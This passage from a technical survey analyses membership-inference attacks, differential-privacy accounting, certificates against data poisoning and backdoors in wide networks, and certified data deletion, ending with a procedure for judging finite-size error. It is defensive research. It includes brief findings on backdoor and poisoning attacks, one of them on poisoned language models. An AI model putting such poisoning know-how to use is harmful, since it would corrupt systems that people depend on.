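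The simulations also cover three more complex models: regression on hidden factors, regression on a time series, and a random-feature network. In all three, the advantage rises with the number of parameters once that number is large enough. None of the simulations measures how the best attack performs at a very low false positive rate.

The linear model has another limitation, unrelated to sample size. In the main simulation, with n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ = 1, the predicted test error never falls below 2, the error of always predicting zero. Adding parameters brings the error down towards 2 while making members easier to detect. The result therefore describes a trade-off between test error and privacy among models too inaccurate to deploy.

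### When more parameters help privacy

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) studies logistic regression on data where larger models can be more accurate. A small group of features determines the label. The model can use the many remaining weak features, whose total variance is fixed, to fit label noise without much effect on new predictions.

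Their attacker sees the true label as well as the prediction. The analysis uses the same leave-one-out idea as the backdoor equations. Let v be the score that a sample would get from a model trained without it. In the proportional limit, adding the sample to the training set changes its score to the z that solves

z = v + γ(y − 1/(1 + e^(−z)))

where y is the label, 0 or 1, and γ measures how strongly a sample affects its own score. If γ = 4, for example, a sample with label 1 and v = 0 moves to z = 1.04, and the model's confidence in the correct label rises from 50% to 74%. The attacker looks for this pull towards the label.

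Whether more parameters harm privacy depends on how the defender adjusts regularisation as the model grows.

| How the defender sets regularisation | Effect of more parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the ridge penalty fixed | The attacker's advantage tends to 100% |
| Minimises test error | Test error falls and the advantage rises |
| Holds the attacker's advantage fixed | Test error falls |
| Holds test error fixed | The advantage falls |

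The first row is a theorem that holds even for a crude attacker who applies one fixed loss threshold to every record. The other rows describe patterns in numerical solutions of the limit equations and in neural networks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a Transformer for translation. In the networks, early stopping replaces the ridge penalty. The benefit in the last two rows appears only when the target test error is low enough, and Tan and colleagues do not claim it is universal.

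The 2022 paper finds that a stronger ridge penalty instead increases the advantage when κ is large, but for an attacker who doesn't see labels. In the earlier table's setting at κ = 10, a very strong penalty raises this attacker's advantage from 48% to about 52%. The attacker uses only the spread of the predictions, which the penalty reduces more for non-members than for members. An attacker who sees labels has a perfect test without a penalty, because the training fit is exact, so a penalty can only make that attack harder. An assessor should therefore find out whether an attacker could know the labels before recommending regularisation as a defence.

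The evidence for finite sizes is again strongest near the centre of the distribution. Tan and colleagues compare predicted score distributions with histograms for four samples, using n = 500 and 500 trials each, and find a strong match. With 500 trials, an event with a probability of 0.1% is more likely than not to be missing from the histogram. They also express all the trade-offs in terms of advantage, but a larger model with the same advantage as a smaller one could be more vulnerable at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

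### Attackers with few reference samples

The best test requires exact knowledge of the data distribution. A real attacker or auditor usually has to learn about it from reference samples, which are records from the same population that were not used for training. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) examines how many such samples an attacker needs to match one who knows the distribution exactly.

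They answer the question for a simple release. The defender publishes the average of n Gaussian records with p features, plus Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is ρ times that of the data. After rescaling the features to be independent with variance 1, an informed attacker can multiply the target record by the published average, both measured from the population mean, and add up the products. For members the total has a mean of p/n. For non-members it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(p(1/n + ρ²)). The ratio of the member mean to this standard deviation is

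√(p / (n + n²ρ²))

so the attack works only if p is at least comparable to n + n²ρ². Without added noise the ratio is √κ, and the proportional limit describes an attack of intermediate strength.

Rescaling the features requires their covariance. Haghifam and colleagues prove that if the attacker doesn't know the covariance, any successful attack needs at least on the order of n + n²ρ² reference samples, however many features there are. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million samples, a hundred times the size of the training set. If the attacker knows the covariance and p is large enough, the requirement falls to the order of the smaller of n and 1/ρ², which is 100 here. (The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these are only orders of magnitude.)

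Common attacks train a few models like the target on reference samples and set a threshold from their outputs. This takes a number of samples proportional to n, and these attacks can't make use of many more. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate the risk from an attacker with plentiful data. Their proof covers only mean estimation, and the need for more than about n samples arises only when the added noise is larger than the sampling error. Still, if an audit finds less leakage than a limit formula predicts, the formula may still be correct, because the auditor may know less than the attacker in the theorem.

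### Privacy accounting over many training steps

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, however much the attacker knows. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set E of outcomes,

P(M(S) in E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) in E) + δ

If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, a membership test with false positive rate α has a true positive rate of at most e^ε·α + δ. The probabilities come only from the randomness in training, so the guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the dataset and records. At low false positive rates, δ can dominate the bound, so it has to be accurate even when it is around one in a million.

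Noisy SGD is a common way to train privately. At each step, the defender draws a random batch of m records from the n in the dataset, limits the length of each record's gradient, averages the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. Every step reveals a little about each record, and privacy accounting adds up this leakage over T steps.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, do this with a central limit theorem. The attacker's evidence from one step is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the step's output is with and without the record. The total evidence is a sum over steps, so it is nearly Gaussian when there are many steps and each reveals little. Deciding whether the record was present is then as hard as telling a standard normal variable from one with mean μ, given a single draw. At false positive rate α, no attack can have a true positive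 rate above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ)

If m√T/n tends to c as T grows, the limiting value is

μ = c · √(2(e^(1/s²)·Φ(1.5/s) + 3Φ(−0.5/s) − 2))

where s is the noise level in units of the largest change that replacing one record could make to the step.

This limit is taken as the number of training steps grows and does not require a high dimension. It is relevant here because numerical methods can compute the correct answer almost exactly, so the size and direction of the limit's error can be measured.

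With 60,000 records, batches of 256, 60 passes through the data (about 14,000 steps) and s = 1, the formula gives μ = 0.87. The best attack would then find 1.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 51 of every million members at a false positive rate of one in a million.

These figures are approximations, so the true values could be higher. Dong and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which adds a Berry-Esseen error term γ to both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. In this example, γ is still about 0.025 after 14,000 steps, and the bound is about 16% at both false positive rates, which is far too loose to be useful in the tail.

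Dong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T in the special case where every step satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and the same small ε. Their simulations for μ = 1 suggest an absolute error of about 0.1/T. The error is less than 0.013 after ten steps, but reaching one in a million would take about 100,000 steps.

### The direction of the error

*Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) calculates the distribution of the total evidence numerically. It places the evidence from each step on a fine grid and combines the steps with a fast Fourier transform. Rounding the evidence up to the next grid point gives an upper bound on δ, and rounding it down gives a lower bound, once the method accounts for its other numerical errors.

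One of their examples has T = 500 steps, a noise level of s = 2 and a q = 2% chance that any given record enters each batch. For ε = 1, the calculated δ converges to 2.85 in a million as the grid becomes finer. The Gaussian approximation for this kind of sampling has μ = q√(T(e^(1/s²) − 1)) = 0.238, which gives a δ of 1.15 in a million. The approximation therefore understates δ by a factor of about 2.5, which makes training look more private than it is.

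Random batches explain the direction of the discrepancy. In most steps the record is not in the batch and the output gives almost no evidence of membership, but occasionally the record is in the batch and the evidence is strong. The evidence is therefore skewed towards large positive values, and its sum has a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. The standard correction for skewness multiplies the tail by about exp(skewness · z³/(6√T)), where z is the distance into the tail in standard deviations and T is the number of steps. In the example, the skewness of one step is about 1.75 and z is about 4.1, so the factor is 2.4, close to the measured discrepancy. With 5,000 steps and the same z, it would be about 1.3.

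With fewer steps, even a crude attack can exceed the approximation's maximum. For example, with 100 steps, a 1% chance of entering each batch, a noise level of 1 and a false positive rate of one in a million, an attacker can find at most 1.9 members in a million under the approximation. But an attacker who sees every step could call the record a member if any output, measured along the record's gradient, is more than 5.6 noise standard deviations above its expected value without the record. This attack has the same false positive rate and finds 3.0 members in a million.

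Koskela and Honkela find that the approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of steps but accurate for large ones, such as the tens of thousands often used to train neural networks privately. For a short run or a very small δ, an assessor should use the numerical bound. The older moments accountant also gives valid but looser bounds. In two comparisons with δ between one in a million and one in 10,000, the numerical method allowed about 1.5 times as many steps as the moments accountant for the same guarantee.

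## Guarantees proved in a limit: poisoning certificates and data deletion

Researchers have used limits to support two kinds of guarantee: poisoning certificates for very wide neural networks, and methods for deleting someone's data from a trained model. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. A forecast that is off by a percentage point is usually still useful, but a small error in the limit behind a certificate can make the certificate false.

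### How a wide network becomes a kernel machine

To certify a prediction against poisoning, a defender has to know what the model would have learned from every dataset the attacker could produce. Nobody has a formula for this for ordinary networks, but there is one for infinitely wide networks.

Let f(x) be the network's output. A small training step on sample i moves the weights along the gradient of f(x_i), which changes the output for another input x_t in proportion to

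Q_ti = ⟨∇f(x_t), ∇f(x_i)⟩

where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. In a network of ordinary width, these gradients change as the weights move. In a wider network, each weight has to move less. In the limit the gradients keep their initial values, and Q equals its average over random initial weights. This fixed function of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, and training amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients.

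Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 what happens when a defender trains such a network by gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with a penalty on the output weights. The network converges to a support vector machine (SVM) with kernel Q, whose score for input t is

Σ_i y_i α_i Q_ti

Each α_i lies between 0 and a cap C, which is small when the penalty is strong. Training samples with margins above 1 have α_i = 0, those with margins below 1 have α_i = C, and those with margins of exactly 1 can have any value from 0 to C.

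Unlike the proportional limit, this limit takes the width to infinity while keeping the dataset the same. It also fixes the features before training, so it excludes networks that learn their own features, such as the trigger detector that Seddik and Seddik analysed.

### Certificates for changed features and flipped labels

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) writes the attacker's problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Its yes/no variables encode the three cases for α_i, so its linear constraints describe the outcome of training. A solver then looks for the attack that pushes the score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign under that attack, the prediction is certified.

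Gosch and colleagues assume the attacker can change the features of some samples by up to δ each and, in a backdoor attack, can also change the test input. Because these changes alter the kernel, they calculate upper and lower bounds for each kernel entry and let the entries vary independently within those bounds. A real attack usually can't push every entry to its worst value at once, so the certificate may miss some robust predictions. When they attacked the kernel machine directly, they found little room to improve the certificate at small δ but more at large δ.

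They test the method on classifying nodes in graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. Graphs suit the method because the solver's running time depends on the number of labelled samples, and often only a few nodes have labels. The two-class version of the Cora-ML dataset has 20 labelled nodes and 1,215 unlabelled ones, and the two-class version of WikiCS has 20 labelled and 4,640 unlabelled. Some predictions remained certified even when the attacker could perturb every labelled node. In a test on Cora-ML where the attacker controlled 10% of the unlabelled nodes, nearly all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores the links, for δ up to about 0.1.

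Label flipping is easier to analyse because it leaves the kernel unchanged. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives an exact certificate for infinitely wide networks. It certifies a prediction if and only if no allowed set of flips changes it. The paper applies the certificate to six real graph datasets and two kinds of synthetic graph. The table shows the share of predictions on 50 test nodes from two-class Cora-ML that stay the same under the worst single set of flips.

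| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Graph convolutional network | Network that ignores the links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 47% | 40% |
| 4 | 44% | 39% |
| 6 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% |

These are collective certificates, which assume that the attacker must choose one poisoned dataset for all the test nodes. Individual certificates cover an attacker who can choose different flips for each node, and with four flips no prediction is individually certified for any of the networks. Any one node can therefore be misclassified by some set of four flips, although no single set changes more than 56% of the graph convolutional network's predictions. An assessor concerned about an attack on one particular prediction needs the individual certificate.

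### Certifying 1,000 flips on CIFAR-10

The exact method is practical for at most a few hundred labelled samples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, make it much faster by choosing a strong penalty. Suppose that for every training sample i

Σ_j |Q_ij| ≤ 1/C

Since no α_j can exceed C, no training sample can then have a margin above 1, whatever the labels. Every α_i therefore equals C, and the prediction is the sign of Σ_i y_i Q_ti, a weighted vote of the training labels. The best attack flips the labels that support the current prediction, strongest first, until the sign changes, and the number of flips gives the exact certificate.

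On CIFAR-10, the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues certifies some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The earlier method of Levine and Feizi (2021) certified none beyond 500. Levine and Feizi's method splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, and its analysis assumes that one flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with the exact number of flips each classifier can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a regression loss, splitting the data into 10 parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts.

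The certified CIFAR-10 network is very simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its inputs are features that another network, SimCLR, learned from the images without labels. Its kernel is therefore essentially the inner product of two feature vectors. In a two-class problem with the strong penalty, the network would reduce to the averaging classifier from the discussion of adversarial training. The certificate assumes that the SimCLR features are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the images used to learn them.

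### What the certificate loses at finite width

Real networks have finite width. All three papers state that if the narrowest layer has width w, the network's output differs from the SVM's by O(ln w/√w), with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(w)). The notation leaves the constants in both expressions unspecified.

A certificate for the SVM requires only that the worst-case score keeps its sign. For the certificate to carry over to a finite network, that score must also be further from zero than the difference between the two models' scores. An exact certificate allows flips until the worst-case score is almost zero, which leaves little room for such a difference.

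The strong-penalty method allows a rough calculation. Take a two-class problem with 50,000 training samples, kernel values of equal size and the largest C that the condition allows. Each label then contributes 1/50,000 to the score, and flipping it changes the score by 2/50,000. A gap of g can therefore do as much damage as 25,000g flips. If the hidden constant in the gap were 1, the cost would be:

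| Width w | ln w/√w | Equivalent number of flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 350 |

At a width of 10,000, the gap could amount to more than 2,000 flips, enough to cancel a certificate of 1,000. With only 20 training samples, the same gap would lower the certificate by about one flip, which is still a large part of the budgets in the Cora-ML table.

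The true constant could be much smaller or larger than 1. In an appendix, Sabanayagam and colleagues give a more detailed bound that grows as R^(3L+1), where L is the network's depth and R limits how far the weights move in training. With R = 2, this factor is 16 for L = 1 and 8,192 for L = 4. They say the bound can't be computed without constants that the literature has not worked out. The appendix also gives the rate as ln w/w, which is much faster than ln w/√w, although it cites the same earlier work for both. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, an assessor should assume the slower rate.

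Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certificate "incomplete", meaning that it underestimates robustness, when the network is not wide enough. But a certificate computed for the SVM could also overestimate the network's robustness, by certifying a prediction that an attacker can change.

The bound also compares a network and an SVM trained on one dataset, and the papers do not state it for all poisoned datasets at once. This is enough if the attacker must choose a dataset before the defender draws the initial weights and the same constants hold for every dataset. An attacker who knows the initial weights, perhaps because the defender published the random seed, could search for a dataset on which the two models disagree.

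For label flips, a stronger guarantee that covers all possible flips at once seems provable. There are about 10^2127 ways to flip up to 1,000 of 50,000 binary labels, but the failure probability falls exponentially with width. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a width of 10,000 would be enough to cover them all. Feature changes are harder to cover because an attacker can choose from infinitely many datasets.

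The experiments do not show how large the gap is. Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. solve the kernel problem and report results only for the infinite-width limit. Mohgaonkar et al. also certify finite-width networks, but for those they switch to a method by Sosnin et al. that tracks bounds on the weights during training. This method does not rely on the kernel equivalence, and they describe its guarantees as overly loose.

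A defender can avoid the problem by deploying the SVM instead of the network. The certificate then applies to the deployed model with no finite-width error. This is practical for a graph with 20 labels and for CIFAR-10 with the strong penalty, which removes the need to solve a training problem.

### Deleting a training point

When someone asks a company to delete their record, the company may also have to remove the record's influence from its models. Retraining without the record would do this, but is often expensive. A cheaper method starts from the trained coefficients β̂ and takes one Newton step:

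β̂ − H⁻¹g

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of the training objective without the deleted record, both evaluated at β̂. For ridge regression the objective is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the coefficients that retraining would. For logistic regression and most other losses, the step leaves a small error of length r, which might reveal something about the record, so the defender adds random noise to the coefficients.

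Earlier work by Guo and colleagues and by Sekhari and colleagues found that one noisy step is enough in the classical limit. Zou and colleagues show that when p is comparable to n, one step is not enough even to delete a single record, but two are. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one step is enough. The last two papers share three authors and use the same proportional limit and general class of models, so something else must explain the difference.

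The earlier results rely on assumptions that fail in this limit. Some require the curvature of each sample's loss to stay between two positive constants in every direction. Pandey and colleagues use ridge regression as a counterexample. Each sample's share of the penalty is λ/n, so the curvature of its loss in directions orthogonal to the sample's features is only 2λ/n, which tends to zero as n grows. Both papers relax these assumptions.

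### Why one paper needs two steps and the other needs one

The definition of successful deletion determines the noise, and Zou and colleagues use a different definition from Pandey and colleagues. Zou and colleagues require the noisy result of deletion and a noisy version of the retrained model to satisfy the differential-privacy inequality with δ = 0, so the probabilities of any outcome under the two differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Their noise vector b has density proportional to exp(−c‖b‖). If the two models are a distance r apart before noise is added, the logarithm of this density changes by at most cr, so c = ε/r meets the requirement. In p dimensions, the average length of this noise is p/c, or pr/ε.

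Pandey and colleagues instead use the Gaussian trade-off from privacy accounting, with ε in place of its parameter μ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε in each coordinate satisfies this definition, and its length is about √p·r/ε. The first definition therefore requires noise √p times as long.

A rough estimate explains the number of steps. Scale the features so that a typical input has length 1, and let p = n. Deleting one record changes the score of each other sample by about 1/√n. A Newton step ignores terms of the size of the squares of these changes, about 1/n each, and over n samples they combine into an error of length r ≈ 1/√n. A second step reduces r to about 1/n^1.5. The noise that reaches a new input's score is the length of the noise vector divided by √p. With ε = 1 and all constants set to 1, this gives:

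| Method | Noise in a score, n = p = 100 | Noise in a score, n = p = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, probability-ratio definition | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps, probability-ratio definition | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One step, Gaussian definition | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Scores are of order 1, so the noise in the first row ruins the predictions at every n. In the classical limit, p stays fixed while r shrinks, and one step is enough under either definition. A real problem appears in the proportional limit that does not appear in the classical limit, but whether it requires a second step depends on the definition.

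Pandey and colleagues attribute the extra step to the "sub optimality" of the probability-ratio definition, which they say forces the defender to add too much noise. But that definition also gives more protection for the same ε. Suppose an adversary tries to detect models that went through deletion, and wrongly flags one retrained model in a million. With ε = 1, the adversary can detect at most 2.7 in a million under the probability-ratio definition and at most 87 in a million under the Gaussian one. Reducing the Gaussian ε to 0.2 gives about the same protection as the probability-ratio definition at this false positive rate. This takes five times as much noise, but the noise still shrinks as n grows. The argument for one step therefore still holds, unless the defender needs a fixed bound on the probability ratio for arbitrarily rare outcomes.

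The guarantees also limit how fast the number of deletions can grow with the sample size n. Zou and colleagues allow it to grow more slowly than n^(1/3), with extra steps if necessary, while Pandey and colleagues require it to grow somewhat more slowly than n^(1/4) for their single step. At a million samples, these expressions equal 100 and about 32, but they are growth rates, so a defender can't read them as the number of records that can safely be deleted.

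Finite-size error affects a deletion guarantee more gradually than it affects a poisoning certificate. The defender sets the noise from a bound on the error r. If the true error is twice the bound, the guarantee still holds with ε doubled. For an intended ε of 1, this raises the permitted probability ratio from 2.7 to 7.4.

Both guarantees hold for any choice of deleted records up to the allowed number, but only for most randomly drawn datasets. Zou and colleagues chose this form because the worst-case values of the quantities they need to bound can be infinite. An attacker who contributes data and later requests its deletion can try to make the dataset one of the exceptions. For example, a record with a very long feature vector can move the coefficients so far that the Newton step is no longer accurate, and some of the record's influence may remain after deletion. As with one-sample poisoning,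 limiting the length of feature vectors makes this attack harder.

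## How to judge the gap before relying on the theory

The table compares each limit with what researchers found at finite size or with an exact calculation. The last two columns show whether more data would reduce the error and whether the error hides a danger.

| Case and limit | Prediction | Finding | Source of error | Shrinks as n grows? | Makes the system look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
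| Least squares at κ = 0.95, proportional limit | Excess error of 19 | 21.1 on average at n = 200 | Finite size | Yes, as 1/n | Safer |
| Backdoor in a linear classifier, proportional limit | Clean accuracy rises and attack success peaks | Same on CIFAR-10, though the classical limit misses the rise | Finite size, small | Yes | No clear direction |
| Adversarial training, proportional limit with an ℓ2 attack | The defence lowers robust error | It raises robust error from 16% to 31% if the attack targets the signal (κ = 5) | Wrong attack | No | Safer |
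| Non-Gaussian data at κ = 0.05, proportional limit | 18% error under attack | 36% | Wrong distribution | No | Safer |
| Poisoned language models, fixed poisoned share | Larger datasets need more poison | 250 documents were enough at every size tested | Wrong scaling | No, it grows | Safer |
| Adversarial examples, high-dimensional concentration | Errors lie close to almost every image | About one forced extra error per 100 CIFAR-10 images at most | Images do not meet the premise | No | Less safe |
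| Membership inference, proportional limit | False positive rate of 1 in a million | 2.8 in a million at n = 100 | Finite size, in the tail | Yes | Less safe |
| Privacy accounting, many training steps | δ of 1.15 in a million | 2.85 in a million after 500 steps | Skewed evidence | With steps, not with n | Safer |
| Poisoning certificates, infinite width | No allowed attack changes the prediction | Nobody has measured the gap for finite networks | Finite width | With width, not with n | Possibly safer |
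| Data deletion, classical limit | One noisy step is enough | When p is comparable to n, the answer depends on the privacy definition | Wrong scaling | Not at fixed κ | Safer or more accurate |

In the accurate cases, the theory predicted an average or the shape of a curve for a linear model. Researchers used the actual κ and the measured means and covariance, and they tested the same attack as in the theorem. That left only finite-size error, which was small.

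In most of the misleading cases, the mathematics was correct but described a different problem. The attack or the distribution differed from the one in the theorem, a quantity that the theorem held fixed varied in practice, or the event of interest was too rare to check with the simulations. The theory was misleading even for the language models, which had by far the largest training sets in the table, so a large dataset does not make it safe to rely on.

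Most of the errors make a system look safer than it is, partly because an attacker can choose things that a theorem treats as random. Finite-size and distributional errors can make it look either safer or less safe, so an assessor has to find out which.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Write the threat in the theory's units. This means calculating κ, choosing the norm that measures the attack, deciding how the budget changes with p, and deciding whether the attacker controls a number of samples or a share of them. If the threat does not fit these units, the theorem doesn't cover it, and no later step can fix that.
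2. Measure the distance from any threshold. Finite-size error and scatter can both be large near one, even when n is large.
3. Simulate the theory's own model at the real n and p. The synthetic data satisfy every assumption except infinite size, so any gap is finite-size error, apart from sampling noise and programming mistakes.
4. Run a Gaussian surrogate beside the real data, with the same n and p. Finite-size error should affect both similarly, so a gap between them is mainly distributional error. If the theory accepts a measured covariance, one synthetic dataset can serve for both this step and the previous one.
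5. Let the attacker choose whatever the theorem assumes to be random. An average over random draws describes accidents better than it describes attacks.
6. Check whether the decision rests on a mean, a tail or a worst case. A formula can be accurate for one of these and badly wrong for another.
7. Set a margin according to the direction of the error. An error that hides a danger usually costs more than one that exaggerates it.

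The first two steps take little time and can rule the theory out before anyone runs a simulation.

### Units and thresholds

Some real attacks don't fit the usual measures of perturbation size. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation to find small perturbations. Cropping can change most of the pixels in an image by large amounts, so a theorem about small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets doesn't apply to it.

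The location of a threshold depends on the loss as well as on κ. For least squares it is at κ = 1. For logistic regression without a penalty, it is the κ above which some linear classifier fits every training label, so that the weights grow without limit. Take two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, for which the best possible accuracy is 84%. The min-max argument used for least squares puts the threshold at the smallest value, over t, of

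E[(Z − t(1 + U))₊²]

where Z and U are independent standard normal variables and negative values count as zero. The minimum is about 0.27.

The CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment has κ = 0.32, which is far from 1 but close to the threshold for logistic regression if airplanes and automobiles are about as hard to separate as these Gaussian classes. The penalty keeps the weights finite, but the results may depend heavily on its size. Without using any theory, an assessor can test whether the training data are separable by fitting the classifier with almost no penalty and seeing whether it gets every training label right.

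### The doubling test

A simulation at the real n and p gives the finite-size error at one size. The doubling test estimates how quickly that error shrinks by simulating the model at n and at 2n with the same κ. If the error is proportional to 1/n, doubling n halves it, so twice the second result minus the first gives the limit, which the assessor can compare with the limit formula.

For least squares, the exact formula gives the averages that a simulation with unlimited runs would produce. With κ = 0.95 and noise of variance 1, they are:

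| n | p | Exact mean excess error | Twice this mean minus the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 23.75 | |
| 200 | 190 | 21.11 | 18.5 |
| 400 | 380 | 20.00 | 18.9 |

The limit is 19, so the last extrapolated value is within 1% of it. The difference between the last two means, 1.11, also estimates the remaining error at n = 400, which is exactly 1.00.

The calculation assumes that the error is of order 1/n. If the error were of order 1/√n, the last two means would give 17.3 instead. Results at three sizes help identify the order. A ratio near 2 between the first drop in the mean and the second suggests 1/n, and a ratio near 1.4 suggests 1/√n. Here the means fall by 2.64 and then by 1.11, a ratio of 2.4.

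Proofs don't settle how large the gap is. Misiakiewicz and Saeed cite bounds by Cheng and Montanari in which the relative error is of order 1/√n for the bias and 1/n for the variance, ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds apply to a single dataset, where the deviation includes random scatter, so the error in an average over many datasets may shrink faster. For penalties other than the squared length of the weights, Yaakoubi and colleagues approximate the penalty with a quadratic function, and their bounds on the error from that approximation shrink only as 1/√n.

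Simulation results are noisy, and extrapolating from them amplifies the noise. With 1,000 training runs at each of the two larger sizes, the extrapolated value of 18.9 has a standard error of about 0.6, which is more than half the finite-size error at n = 400. The assessor can reduce the standard error to about 0.15 by calculating the effect of label noise exactly for each set of training features instead of drawing random labels.

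If the model uses a measured covariance, an assessor can double the dimension p by building each input from two independent blocks with that covariance. Dividing the class mean and the trigger by √2 in each block preserves their total strength. The assessor must also divide any ℓ∞ budget per feature by √2, but keep the fraction of poisoned samples and the penalty per sample the same.

Halving a real dataset doubles κ because p stays the same, so it can't replace a test that holds κ fixed. With p fixed at 190, cutting the sample size from 400 to 200 raises the mean excess error of least squares from 0.9 to 21.1, almost entirely because κ changes.

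### Where the doubling test fails

The test becomes unreliable close to a threshold. At κ = 0.99, the exact means for n = 200, 400 and 800 are 198, 132 and 113, and the limit is 99. Extrapolating from the first two means gives 66, which is a third too low, while the last two give 94. The ratio of successive falls is 3.5, but it would be 2 if the error were already proportional to 1/n. In this model the extrapolated value is always too low, so someone who trusts it will underestimate the error.

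Simulations may contain no events in the tails. If an assessor applies the test to the one-in-a-million false positive rate from the membership-inference example, drawing 100,000 independent scores at n = 100 and again at n = 400, the chance that neither run produces a false positive is about two in three, in which case the extrapolated rate is zero. Measuring the rate at n = 400 to within about 10% would take around 70 million scores.

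The test can't detect errors that do not shrink as n grows. If the real data are not Gaussian, simulations of the Gaussian model still converge, but to the wrong value. A simulation that holds the poisoned share fixed may also give stable results even if the real attacker controls a fixed number of samples.

### Cross-checks that share the error

Generalised cross-validation estimates test error from training error, so an assessor can use it without knowing the covariance. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate is close to the true test error over a range of penalties that includes zero.

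For least squares, the method divides the average squared training error by (1 − p/n)². At n = 200 and p = 190, with noise of variance 1, this estimate averages exactly 20. The limit also gives 20, which is 19 plus 1 for the noise in the test label. The true average test error is 22.1, so an assessor who compared the limit with this estimate would see agreement and miss the finite-size error.

Leaving out one sample at a time has the opposite problem. Each model trains on only 199 samples, so the estimate averages 24.75. A simulation or a separate test set avoids both errors. Both kinds of cross-validation also measure performance on inputs that no attacker has modified, so neither can be used to check a predicted attack success rate.

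### Building and reading a Gaussian surrogate

Flynn and colleagues generate synthetic CIFAR-10 images with a method that is easy to copy. They subtract the average training image, estimate the class mean and average the covariances of the two classes. For numerical stability, they then add 0.0001 times the average variance to every eigenvalue. To draw an image, they multiply a vector of independent standard normal variables by the Cholesky factor of the covariance (a triangular square root), and add or subtract the class mean.

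Averaging the covariances gives both classes the same spread, so any real difference in spread between airplanes and automobiles looks like a failure of the Gaussian assumption. A second surrogate with a separate covariance for each class would show how much of the gap comes from that difference.

The amount added to the eigenvalues could hide a vulnerability, because the most damaging triggers lie along low-variance directions, where the added amount may exceed the true variance. It is harmless in this experiment. A trigger's influence depends on λ + τs², where λ is the penalty, τ is the average curvature of the loss and s² is the variance along the trigger. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and the curvature of the logistic loss is also at most 1/4, so the added amount changes this sum by at most about 6% of λ. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, the surrogate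 could noticeably understate the attack's effect.

An easier check than using a surrogate is to plot a histogram of a trained model's scores for each class. In the MNIST experiment by Yaakoubi and colleagues, this was enough to reveal the problem.

The histogram should show scores along the trained weights, not positions along the line between the class centres. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that with a ridge penalty and unequal variances, the average weights generally point in a different direction from that line. A histogram along the line could therefore look Gaussian even when the scores are not.

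If the scores form clumps, a natural next step is to use a surrogate with one Gaussian per cluster, such as one per digit instead of one per class. The surrogate should reproduce both the centres and the spreads of the clusters, because Yaakoubi and colleagues' formula for clustered data shows that both can make the scores non-Gaussian.

### The attacker's choices and the margin

In their backdoor experiments, Flynn and colleagues choose the poisoned images at random from the airplanes. A real attacker could choose particular images, as well as the trigger's direction and strength. Flynn and colleagues do repeat the attack with several test-trigger strengths to check that the shape of the success curve does not depend on their main setting.

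The limit's equations take seconds to solve, so an assessor can use them to try many triggers and poisoned shares, then run the most damaging ones against the real model. The assessor still needs to test the real model because the equations can reveal only the weaknesses of the model they describe. The attack should also be designed for the defence being tested. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 13 published defences and defeated all of them.

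The number of attempts matters when the decision depends on a rare event. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that can only query a model usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade it. Even if the attacker learns nothing from one query to the next, an attack with a 0.1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. The assessor should therefore judge the limit's prediction against the number of attempts the system allows.

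Suppose the formula predicts an attack success rate of 10%, a Gaussian surrogate gives 11% and the real data give 14%. Finite-size error then accounts for one point of the gap and distributional error for three. For the case tested, the best estimate is the measured 14%. The formula is useful for nearby untested cases, such as other trigger strengths. For those, the assessor should add a margin to the prediction of at least the four points of known error, plus an allowance for variation between training runs.

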